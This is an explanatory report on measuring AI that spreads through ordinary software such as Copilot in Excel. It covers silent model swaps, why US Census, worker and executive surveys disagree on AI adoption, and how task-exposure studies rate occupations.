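# Measuring AI that spreads through ordinary software

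## What does it mean for AI to spread through ordinary software?

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that reaches people as a feature of software they already use for another purpose. The program in which the feature sits, such as a spreadsheet, an email client or a code editor, is its host software. A standalone AI product, by contrast, is one that people open in order to use AI; the chatbot ChatGPT is the best-known example. Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, use the term in much the same way, for products in which an AI model is one component among interfaces, data pipelines and links to existing systems. They studied a Norwegian bank and insurer with roughly 2,300 employees, where a small team was building a model into an internal case-handling tool to interpret incoming documents. The staff who process those cases would go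 on opening the tool they had always opened. (Engineers also say "embedded AI" of models that run on small devices such as sensors, which is a different subject.)

How much users know about their use of AI varies by feature. Text autocomplete suggests the next few words of an email as the writer types, and the writer accepts them with a keystroke, perhaps dozens of times a day, without ever requesting a suggestion. A spreadsheet assistant answers plain-language requests in a pane beside the cells, so its user at least knows that something other than a formula is answering. An automatic meeting summary requires no action from most of the people it affects. For example, one participant may switch it on and eight people receive the minutes. It isn't obvious how many of the eight "used AI", and surveys that ask them will probably miss some.

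### Capability, availability, use and effects

People who say that AI is spreading may mean its capability, availability, use or effects. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. Availability is where software makers have built it in. Use has two parts: adoption, which is whether a person or firm uses AI at all in a given period, and intensity of use, which is how much, how often and for how many tasks an adopter uses it. Effects are whatever turns out differently because of that use. Diffusion is the spread of a capability through a population over time, and a claim about diffusion needs evidence on availability and use, which a capability test can't supply.

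A stronger model raises AI capability on the day its developer finishes it, but it may change nothing in a given office. According to the notice in itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, Microsoft offered Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products for office work, but left it off until an administrator enabled it. If the administrator did not enable it, the staff had the same features as before.

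AI features can also be available to far more people than use them. In October 2025, Microsoft began building its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote for business customers on two of its main plans, who had previously needed a separate licence (Redmond Magazine, *Microsoft Rolls Out Built-In Copilot and New Icons Across Office Apps*, 2025). Seven months later, Fortune (2026) reported that under 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or about 20 million at most, paid for Copilot features. Payment is a poor measure of use, because some people pay without using the features and others use them without paying, so the real gap may be narrower than these figures suggest.

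ChatGPT's early months are the usual example of use rising while the model changes little. It reached 100 million users within two months of launch, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents as evidence for the view that AI will diffuse fast. The review also gives the reply from people who expect slow diffusion, that sign-ups are the wrong measure because what matters economically is how deeply firms integrate the technology into their work. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly distinguishes adopters that apply AI in at least one function from adopters that have AI built into their recurring processes.

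The effects of an AI feature can keep growing after people stop using it. Excel's COPILOT function, a preview feature, sent a request and some cells to a language model and put the answer in the sheet. Microsoft withdrew it on 14 September 2026, but answers already calculated stay in old workbooks as stored values, according to Microsoft's current help page, *COPILOT Function*. For example, a sales team might share a workbook in December in which the function had marked each customer comment as positive or negative in August. More decisions would then depend on the model's output every week, although nobody could use the function any longer.

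### One spreadsheet suggestion, from training to customer

Suppose a clerk at a furniture wholesaler has 200 complaints in an Excel workbook. She opens Copilot in Excel, the assistant in the side pane, and asks it to sort the complaints by cause and propose a refund for each.

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trained the model that answers her. The developer keeps a large record of the training, including the data, the logs of each run and the scores on internal tests, and publishes part of it. Microsoft can test the finished model before building on it. The wholesaler probably won't test it, and the clerk may not know the model's name.

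When she presses Enter, Excel sends text to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call another company's model. An earlier version of Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* describes how Excel joined the user's words and the contents of the chosen cells into a single prompt, such as an instruction to classify ten values into four categories, and sent it to a model running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The request can leave a record with Microsoft and perhaps a second one with the developer, depending on the product and the model. For Claude models in Excel, Microsoft lists Anthropic as a subprocessor, a firm that handles data on Microsoft's behalf. For Claude Fable 5 in Copilot Cowork, however, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses as an independent processor under its own terms, according to the notice that itelio copied. Even a developer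 that keeps the text may learn little from it about who is using AI, because it receives a paragraph about broken chairs from a Microsoft service, and that paragraph may not identify the wholesaler or the clerk.

A silent update changes the model behind a feature without the user choosing the change or being clearly told about it. Excel appears to have had one in the summer of 2026. On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun sending some Copilot requests to its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) attributes the switch to cost and rules about where data may be stored, and says the two outside developers still handled most Copilot traffic. The volume was small, at tens of thousands of prompts a week across Excel and Outlook, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed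 AI Models in Office Apps* (2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook* notes that the story relied on one anonymous insider and that Microsoft declined to comment.

Sixteen days later the company itself confirmed the main point. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how its staff took a model they had trained for programming and trained it further in a practice version of Excel. The model attempted spreadsheet tasks, a grader scored the results, and the scores were used to adjust the model's parameters. That model was now live in Excel. Microsoft AI says it matches the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and costs less. The quality claim is based on user feedback, for which Microsoft AI gives no figures. On its July earnings call Microsoft told investors that "every model is substitutable".

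Our clerk would have had trouble noticing the switch. The model menu in Excel is set to "Auto" by default, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips*, and any other choice resets when the user closes the program, according to its *What is Copilot in Excel?*. Office Watch found the same button in the same place, and a menu that listed only OpenAI and Anthropic models. Microsoft holds the full record of the switch, and the wholesaler may hold part of it. If the wholesaler has auditing turned on, Microsoft's documentation shows that the log has fields for the name, version and provider of the model behind each exchange, so an administrator who compared June with July might spot a new name. Some changes are easier to notice, because Microsoft promises an on-screen indicator in other Copilot products when a Claude model is in use.

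The clerk reads the proposed refunds, changes a few and accepts the rest. Acceptance is perhaps the most informative event in the chain, because it separates answers that people relied on from answers they ignored. Microsoft collects this kind of data in at least one product. It reports that programmers accept code from its own model about 10% more often than code from two small rival models. The employer's log is less detailed. It records the clerk's identity, the time, the host program and the files that Copilot read, but in Microsoft's example the messages appear as ID numbers without their wording, and none of the common fields records whether the user kept the answer. An outside developer whose model wrote the suggestion won't learn whether the clerk accepted it unless Microsoft shares that information.

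Finally, a customer gets a letter offering £40 for a cracked table leg. The wholesaler keeps the letter and the workbook. Neither necessarily shows that AI was used, because an accepted suggestion is stored in the cell as an ordinary value. The old COPILOT function left a trace as long as its formula stayed in the cell, but Microsoft advised anyone who wanted stable answers to paste them back as plain values, which removes the formula. The customer can't see the prompt or the model, or tell whether the clerk thought about her case.

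### Why embedded AI goes unnoticed

AI spreads through ordinary software largely because it is on by default. When Microsoft rearranged the Copilot buttons in Excel in April 2026, it told administrators that the assistant would stay on for licensed users and that nobody had to do anything (Microsoft, *Copilot entry point changes in Excel*, 2026). Most of the new AI features that Microsoft (2025) had announced earlier for four Office programs also required no action. In July 2026, administrators had about two weeks to object before models run by OpenAI itself switched on automatically in Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026). These notices go to the IT department, and if it is too busy to act on them, the firm can end up with AI that nobody there decided to adopt.

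Bundling also makes AI easier to miss, because a feature included in an existing price produces no purchase order or budget line. The terms of access change too, so an office manager may not know which staff currently have the assistant. Collab365's *Microsoft adds live Copilot formulas to Excel cells*, on a community site, says that the free Copilot Chat stopped connecting to desktop Excel after April 2026, while Microsoft's help page describes a "Basic" tier with standard access to Copilot in Excel for people without the paid add-on.

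Feature names can also make AI less noticeable, since "autocomplete" and "meeting notes" describe what a feature does but not how it works. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026) describes the first AI features in consumer apps as background processes that users were often unaware of, and treats the arrival of Apple's assistant Siri in 2011 as a turn towards visible AI. Copilot is an exception to the habit of using plain feature names, since Microsoft markets it prominently as AI.

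People also stop calling software AI once it becomes familiar. "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" is a remark usually credited to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, but the attribution is uncertain. It goes back to *John McCarthy*, an October 2011 obituary by Bertrand Meyer, who had taken McCarthy's course at Stanford and wrote that he had heard him say it. Meyer's own example was garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory that a program no longer needs, which was once advanced AI and is now part of how a phone works. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found no attribution to McCarthy from his lifetime. Three well-known books on AI rely on a 2012 article to credit him.

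The idea is older. O'Toole lists a 1971 version, credited to Bertram Raphael, in which AI is a collective name for problems that computers can't yet solve properly, and an anonymous one from 1984, "If it works, it isn't AI." McCarthy may well have said the sentence to Meyer, but he probably wasn't the first to have the idea, and the exact wording depends on one man's memory.

### Why evaluators and policymakers want to track it

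Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, list three features of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions around it, and the core technology keeps improving. They judge that AI appears to have all three. Electricity is the textbook example of such a technology.

Technologies of this kind often spread inside other products, as electric motors did inside lifts and washing machines. This complicates the work of evaluators, who test what AI models can do and whether they could help cause severe harm. Their results apply to a particular version of a model, but the public uses a feature, and the model behind that feature may change the following month. Office Watch advises businesses to test each feature separately, because one they approved six months ago may now run on a different model. Outside tests can sometimes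 detect such a change. The stakes are higher when models are more capable. If a software maker put a model with a dangerous ability behind a button that millions of people already have, and its safeguards failed, all of those people would have access to that ability on the day of the update.

Policymakers also care about timing. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability and the effort of reorganising work, all of which would give governments time to prepare. Embedded AI weakens part of that argument, because a firm that already runs Excel has been through procurement and staff training for it and can adopt a new feature without repeating them. People still take longer to change how they work, so a feature may become available within weeks but take years to have an effect.

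But some consequences occur even if nobody changes how they work. For business customers in the EU and the UK who joined after 25 March 2026, the setting that lets Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint use Anthropic's models is on by default. Microsoft states that this processing takes place outside its EU Data Boundary, the area within which it otherwise commits to keeping European customers' data. A data protection authority might therefore find that a firm never decided to send its spreadsheets abroad.

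## How many firms and workers use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

For about two years, surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the government's main survey of firms found that only 5% to 7% of businesses used it. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, favors the explanation that the government asked firms a narrow question, rather than that employees hid their AI use or that firms didn't acknowledge it. The narrow question explains part of the gap, though probably less than the paper suggests. This explanation matters because several early papers had taken the low figure for firms as a sign that AI was spreading slowly.

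### What the Census Bureau asks firms

The firm survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees is split into six panels of roughly 200,000, and each panel gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI.

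The Census Bureau had deliberately worded the question narrowly. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the question was about production, not simple tasks like drafting emails. A bakery that used AI only to write adverts and sort invoices would have had to answer no if it read the question literally, because neither task is part of making bread.

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". Measured use rose from about 10% of firms to 17%, too large an increase to be explained by new adoption in the weeks between. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, finds that the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Manufacturers had apparently been using AI mostly in the office, and had correctly left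 that use out of their answers under the old wording.

Embedded AI was also part of the problem. In the interviews behind the change, firms first answered no and then described AI supplied within their software. Such interviews can't show how often firms make this mistake. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag (2026) lists embedded AI among the main difficulties of measuring AI, because users may not know that their specialised software contains it and surveys may therefore underestimate how far AI has spread.

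The new wording fixes this problem only for firms that know their accounting program contains AI. Firms that don't know will still answer no, and the data don't distinguish them from firms that have no AI.

Respondents can also tick "do not know". About 10–11% did so at the end of 2025, according to Allen, who doubts that this explains much of the disagreement between surveys. Even if every one of those firms used AI, the rate would have gone from 18% to about 29%, well below what some other surveys report. Respondents who confidently answer "no" are a harder problem for measuring embedded AI because, unlike those who tick "do not know", they haven't noticed that they might be missing something.

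### The newest readings, and a second change of wording

The share of firms using AI rose fairly steadily under the November 2025 wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 17.3% of firms using AI in the first two-week period and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

The Census Bureau changed its question again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal departments in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The survey now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that people formerly called it AI. The examples also changed, from mostly techniques, such as machine learning, to uses, such as data analysis, marketing, customer service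 and pricing. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces both versions.

These two edits may well have opposite effects on how many firms report using AI. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and few shopkeepers would say they have one. But a concrete example like pricing could remind them of a feature in their till software. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of "do not know" answers has risen since the change, which suggests that the new name confused some people.

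The headline rate has barely moved. Kent Applied's table shows 24.2% for the two weeks to 18 October and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, its newest reading. If the new wording raised or lowered the rate by a point, the effect would be hard to see, because the series often moves that much for no obvious reason. For example, it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026. Part of the reason is that consecutive surveys go to different panels of firms.

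### Why Europe's figures look higher

European firms appeared to use AI more than American firms did, even though American workers used it more than European workers. The European enterprise survey, which the EU's statistical office Eurostat coordinates across 32 countries, works differently from the American one. It gives each firm a list of eight technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and the generation of written language, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any business purpose, and if so, which purposes. Among EU firms that use AI, about 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes and 23% in accounting, but only 21% use it in production.

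In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average about five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that relationship to the United States, where about 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and projected that 34% used it for some purpose, about the same share as in the Netherlands. When the Census Bureau asked firms about all business functions, 17% reported using AI.

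The measured rate is therefore half the predicted rate, and the true gap is wider. By October 2025 the production rate had reached 10%, while the same method would have predicted 45%. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, so the economists checked whether firm size explained the gap. Excluding those firms from the American data makes little difference. They think the list of technologies is a more likely cause. Two special rounds of the American survey asked about more technologies or more business functions, and both produced higher rates.

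A list of technologies probably does help surveys capture embedded AI. Someone who says no to "AI" may say yes to "speech recognition" after remembering the phone system. But the projection may also be too high. A European firm sees production listed as one of several purposes and can sort its uses among them. An American firm that saw only the old question might reasonably have counted AI-written marketing as part of producing a service, especially if it was a consultancy or an advertising agency. If many firms did that, the old American rate already included some of the other uses, and multiplying it by five counts them again. The economists don't report any test of this. Their conclusion that the disconnect between firms and workers was "mostly illusory" seems premature while half of the projected adoption is still unexplained.

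### When a firm and its workers give different answers

The fullest American evidence comes from a supplement that the Census Bureau added to its regular survey between November 2025 and February 2026. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers, was 32%. About 117,000 businesses replied, but they were only around 10% of those the Bureau approached. If firms interested in AI were more likely to reply, or busier firms less likely, the results could be biased, and the survey data alone aren't enough to tell in which direction.

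The supplement also asked separately whether workers used AI for work tasks. They did in 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. The 23% is higher than the share of firms that said they used AI in any business function. If both shares describe the same set of firms, at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but reported no use in any function. The real share must be higher, because Bonney and colleagues also found firms that used AI in a business function but had no workers using it for tasks. A shop whose website answers customers automatically could be one example.

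Allen cites workplace surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which a fair amount of employees' AI use happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT staff. Allen thinks this "shadow AI" no longer explains much of the gap between surveys, since executives now report high rates of use at their firms. That argument is good for firms whose executives know how their staff use AI, but less convincing for the small businesses that dominate the Census survey, where the person filling in the form may never have discussed AI with the staff.

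A firm and its workers can disagree about whether the firm uses AI even when that use is approved. If an AI assistant is turned on by default in Excel and the administrator leaves it on, its use is formally approved. The owner may still say that the firm doesn't use AI, because they never decided to adopt it.

### What workers report

The worker figures in the original puzzle come largely from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of the American labour market run since 2020. Since August 2024, it has included questions on generative AI, which produces text, images or other material in response to prompts. About 5,000 to 6,000 people usually answer. In November 2025, 41% of the workforce said they used generative AI for their job, up from 31% a year earlier.

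The question includes a definition and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. People know all three as standalone products. A worker who accepts suggested sentences in an email program but never opens a chatbot might well answer no. The survey therefore probably undercounts embedded AI, even though its rate of AI use is much higher than the Census Bureau's.

Comparing the two surveys also suggests that firms miss some of their workers' AI use. According to the Census supplement, 41% of workers are at firms that report any use of AI by workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. If workers used AI only at the firms that report it, about six in seven workers at those firms would have to use it in a given week, which is hard to believe. The surveys don't cover exactly the same people, since the Census Bureau leaves out farms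 and businesses without employees, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) have since tried a more detailed approach in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*. They ask for a worker's exact occupation, then look up its ten most important tasks, because nobody could answer questions about thousands of possible tasks. They ran four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. People are more likely to remember what they did when asked about a named task than when asked about a technology, but they still have to know that AI helped them do it.

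Other surveys of workers give higher figures. In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked workers about AI in a separate household survey, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that about 55% said they used AI on the job, most often to look up information or get technical help. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employed adults in early 2026 found that 50% used AI at work, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), but that figure includes people who use it only a few times a year.

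### How much comes down to counting workers instead of firms

Most American firms are tiny, but large firms have most of the employees and use AI more. The same adoption rates can therefore produce two quite different national figures, depending on whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its workforce. The table combines the size shares in Allen's note with adoption rates by firm size in spring 2026. The rates for the two larger groups come from the Census Bureau, and the other two are assumptions.

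| Employees | Share of all firms | Share of employment | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% (assumed) |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 28% (assumed) |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

For the firm-weighted rate, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms and add up:

(0.95 × 17) + (0.026 × 28) + (0.015 × 32) + (0.009 × 37) ≈ 18%

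For the employment-weighted rate, use the shares of employment instead:

(0.266 × 17) + (0.076 × 28) + (0.097 × 32) + (0.562 × 37) ≈ 31%

The largest firms add a third of a percentage point to the first total and about 21 points to the second. The totals are close to the Census supplement's 18% and 32%, so the assumed rates can't be far wrong.

The figures have risen since, but the gap between them remains. Willison's average rates of AI use for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 were 40.7% for the largest firms, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. The rates for smaller size groups were all between 21% and 24%. Assuming a 23% rate for these smaller firms, the same calculation gives about 23% of firms using AI, accounting for about 34% of employment.

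### Why executives report 78%

The highest of the main American estimates comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives. In November 2025 the bank asked 1,032 of them whether their firms used any of seven kinds of AI technology. When the answers were weighted by employment, 78% of workers were at firms whose executives said the firm used AI.

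Allen attributes a considerable share of the 60-point gap between the executive survey and the Census Bureau's 18% to the mix of firms. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27% of the answers in the executive survey and about 2% in the Census survey, but weighting can't explain that much of the gap. Even in spring 2026, the Census Bureau found AI in only 37% of the largest firms, so no weighting of its results by firm size could produce a higher rate. Its own employment-weighted rate was 32%, which closes 14 points of the gap and leaves 46.

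Some of the rest must come from the list that executives saw, which gave them more of a prompt than the Census Bureau's single question. The list included robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning to process data or images, and text generation with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The rate for text generation alone was 54%, so almost a quarter of workers were at firms that reported some kind of AI but not text generation. Much of that AI may have been older technology inside machines and business software. For example, an executive who reads "image processing using machine learning" might think of the cameras on a packing line.

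That still leaves a gap between 54% and 32%, and there is little evidence to explain it. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form. They may also feel pressure to look modern. Allen suggests that firms were reluctant to admit to using AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, when they worried about security, and that leaders may now be inclined to exaggerate their use. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is.

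Similar surveys elsewhere give similar results. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions, and found that 69% of firms used AI. They note that published estimates of AI adoption differ more than tenfold. The consulting firm McKinsey found an even higher rate, with nearly nine in ten respondents reporting regular use in at least one business function. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so its figure is a poor guide to AI use in ordinary businesses.

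### Does broad wording count trivial use?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still prefer the old Census question. If a firm counts as an AI user because one manager asked a chatbot to shorten an email, then 25% is less impressive than it sounds. The old question at least excluded such use, because it asked only about production.

Much of the use is light. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% used it daily. Gallup's headline rate is 50%, but only 28% used AI a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily. When the Atlanta Fed asked executives how much they used AI themselves, the most common answer was up to an hour a week. Among firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, according to Bonney and colleagues. A rise in any of the headline rates could come almost entirely from people who tried AI once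 or twice.

But the old wording was a poor filter for trivial use, because it sorted AI use by purpose rather than amount. An insurer that ran all its recruitment and bookkeeping through AI would have had to answer no, while a furniture maker that once used AI to adjust a chair design could answer yes. Returning to the old wording would exclude a lot of serious use along with some trivial use. It would especially exclude AI embedded in software for email, spreadsheets, accounting and customer records, because these programs mostly serve functions that the old question left out. It would be better to keep the broad question and ask about frequency separately, as the worker surveys do. Software activity logs can measure depth of use more precisely than respondents can remember it.

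Counting payments is another way to screen out casual use, on the theory that a firm that pays for AI is serious about it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Benaich gives the exact figure as 55.9%. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms.

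Payment data can miss AI built into ordinary software. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* covers 4.6 million firms between 2019 and 2025 and tracks payments for more than 500 AI tools, but it excludes free tools and AI features inside other applications. When a software maker adds an AI assistant to an office package without charging separately, the bank sees the same monthly payment as before.

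### Which figure to use for what

The Census Bureau's firm-weighted rate, currently about 25%, is the figure to use for the share of American businesses that use AI, but it is comparable only with readings since November 2025. The earlier series is still useful only for tracking AI use in production itself between 2023 and 2025. The two series should never be joined in one line on a chart, because the break between them would look like a surge in AI use. Readings since October 2026 also need a separate mark until it is clearer how "Super Intelligence" has affected the answers.

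For questions about jobs, the number of workers who use AI matters more than the number of firms that do. Allen recommends the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of the workforce that uses generative AI, and treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work. But the true share could be higher, because executives can overlook embedded AI like anyone else. An assistant that came with a software update could be available at a firm whose executive answered no.

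Countries can be compared only if their surveys ask firms the same question. The Census Bureau's 25% and the European rates won't show who is ahead until the Bureau regularly gives American firms a list like the European one.

A better question for finding embedded AI than any quoted here would name ordinary features and avoid the word AI. It could ask whether your email program suggests sentences, whether your accounting software sorts expenses by itself, or whether anyone at the firm receives automatic summaries of meetings. People can usually answer questions like these, whatever they believe about the technology. The researcher would then need information from the software makers to work out which features ran on AI at the time, and would have to revise the list constantly because features change so often.

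## What do studies of exposed work tasks measure?

Task-exposure studies measure what AI could do in a job, not whether workers use it. Researchers take a list of each job's tasks and rate whether AI could greatly reduce the time they take. A payroll clerk's tasks get the same rating whether she uses a chatbot, an assistant inside her payroll program or no AI at all. Because these studies don't rely on workers to report their use, they avoid a problem with surveys, which miss embedded AI when people don't realise they are using it.

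### Jobs as lists of tasks

The approach comes from labour economics. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane treated an occupation as a set of tasks and asked which of them a technology could take over or support, according to Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026). Webb later matched the text of AI patents to descriptions of tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked 2,000 online workers whether AI applications could be used for each of 52 human abilities, then used the answers to score 774 occupations, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

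Most of this work relies on O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks people perform in each occupation. The version researchers used in 2023 had 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. It also groups tasks into about 2,000 broader activities, which can hide large differences. For example, the activity of carrying out financial transactions includes both a casino cashier handing over money at a counter and an online merchant working entirely on a computer.

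### The 2023 rubric

The most widely used ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their rubric asks the rater to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The imagined model can take in about 2,000 words of text, and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater then puts each task in one of three classes:

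- No exposure: the model alone can't halve the time the task takes at equal quality, and added software wouldn't change that. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- Exposure to a model alone: a worker using the model through ChatGPT or a similar interface could do the task in half the time or less, at equal quality. Examples are translating a text, editing code and summarising a document of medium length.
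- Exposure only with added software: the model alone wouldn't halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters separately marked tasks that depend on image tools, but Eloundou and colleagues merged them into the software class for every analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters could apply it easily.

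The software class is the closest to embedded AI. One of the rubric's examples is a program that suggests live replies to customer-service staff inside the interface their company already uses. But the class also covers new specialised products, such as legal research tools, that people would open in order to use AI.

Each occupation then gets three scores. The lowest counts only the tasks that a model alone could speed up. The middle score adds half of the software-dependent tasks, on the reasoning that someone still has to invest in the software. The highest adds all of them. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks of equal weight, of which 3 need only a model, 8 need added software and 9 are not exposed:

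Model alone: 3 / 20 = 0.15

Model plus half the software-dependent tasks: (3 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.35

Model plus all the software-dependent tasks: (3 + 8) / 20 = 0.55

This invented occupation is close to the average in the real data. It also shows why counts of exposed workers can jump. If 100,000 people work in it, none of them are in an occupation with more than half its tasks exposed under the first two scores, and all of them are under the third. (The published occupation scores usually give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.)

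### What software added in the 2023 estimates

With a model alone, about 15% of US work tasks could be done in half the time. With software built on the model, the share rose to 47% according to human raters and 56% according to GPT-4, which rated the same tasks. The increase was larger in the share of workers with many exposed tasks. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a model alone, and up to 49% had at least half exposed once software was included. The paper's more often quoted results are that 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half. Those results use the middle score, which depends on an assumption about how much credit to give software.

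The difference between 15% and 47–56% is an early estimate of what embedding could add. For each task that a model by itself could help a worker finish in half the time, raters judged that there were two or three more where it could do so with the right software. Host software gives the model data and tools, and puts the answer where the worker needs it. For example, a model inside a firm's order system could look up where a customer's parcel is, which a chatbot without access to the orders can't do.

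Eloundou and colleagues say they make no prediction about when anyone would develop or adopt such systems. Raters only had to find the software easy to imagine, and didn't consider whether a company could build it at a reasonable price or whether firms would buy it.

The gap also doesn't correspond to the distinction between embedded AI and standalone AI products. In 2023, summarising a document of more than 2,000 words or looking up recent facts counted as needing added software, but ordinary chatbots now do both. Some of the gap has therefore closed without anyone adding AI to host software. Assistants in office programs also now do many tasks in the model-only class, such as drafting a routine email, so the 15% doesn't measure the share of work that would stay with chatbots.

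### How the ratings have aged

The 2023 scores are still widely used. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces them through later studies of which workers need protection or retraining, and finds that these studies often leave out the original paper's warnings. Meanwhile, the O\*NET task list has had twelve quarterly updates since 2023, which added tasks, dropped others and changed some tasks' ratings.

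Several groups redid the ratings in 2026. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) objected that a language model given only a task description relies on what it learned in training to rate it. To test how stable such ratings are, they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When they gave the models news articles and research abstracts relevant to each task, along with facts about the workplace, fewer than 1.6% changed.

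A model that reads the same few articles each time will tend to produce the same labels, so stability doesn't show that the labels are correct. Mouchel and colleagues also had human and AI judges compare the labels where the two methods differed, and the judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. But the AI judges also saw the reasons for each label, and they may have preferred the evidence-based ones because reasons that cite articles read better.

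*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a later paper by the same team, turns the method into an index. The team can re-estimate it as new evidence comes in and keeps each dated release for comparison. Seven open-weight models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. The rubric now describes an AI agent of 2026, which can browse the web and work in standard office programs with the worker's own access. An assistant inside a spreadsheet comes close to meeting this definition of direct exposure, although a rater in 2023 would probably have treated it as added software.

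The software class shrank from 41% of tasks in GPT-4's 2023 ratings to between 12% and 24%, depending on the model. Some of those tasks must have moved to the direct class, which grew under six of the seven models. But the published averages imply that the direct class grew only from 13.5% to between 19% and 25%, so the no-exposure class had the larger net gain. The share of tasks with any exposure fell from 55% to roughly 40%, even though AI improved greatly over those three years.

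AI can't have become less useful, so the drop in the average score from 0.35 in 2023 to 0.31 must come from the rating method. The new instructions make the rater split a task into steps and judge it by the step that takes the most time. When the same seven models rated tasks without the evidence or those instructions, their average score was 0.47. The raters are also fairly small models judging larger ones, which Mouchel and colleagues say may make them conservative.

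Researchers must also choose how much to count software that nobody has built yet. The table shows how many of about 131 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 when software-dependent tasks get no credit, half credit or full credit. The 2026 column uses the version with evidence and without adjustment to usage data.

| Credit for software-dependent tasks | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings with evidence |
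|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

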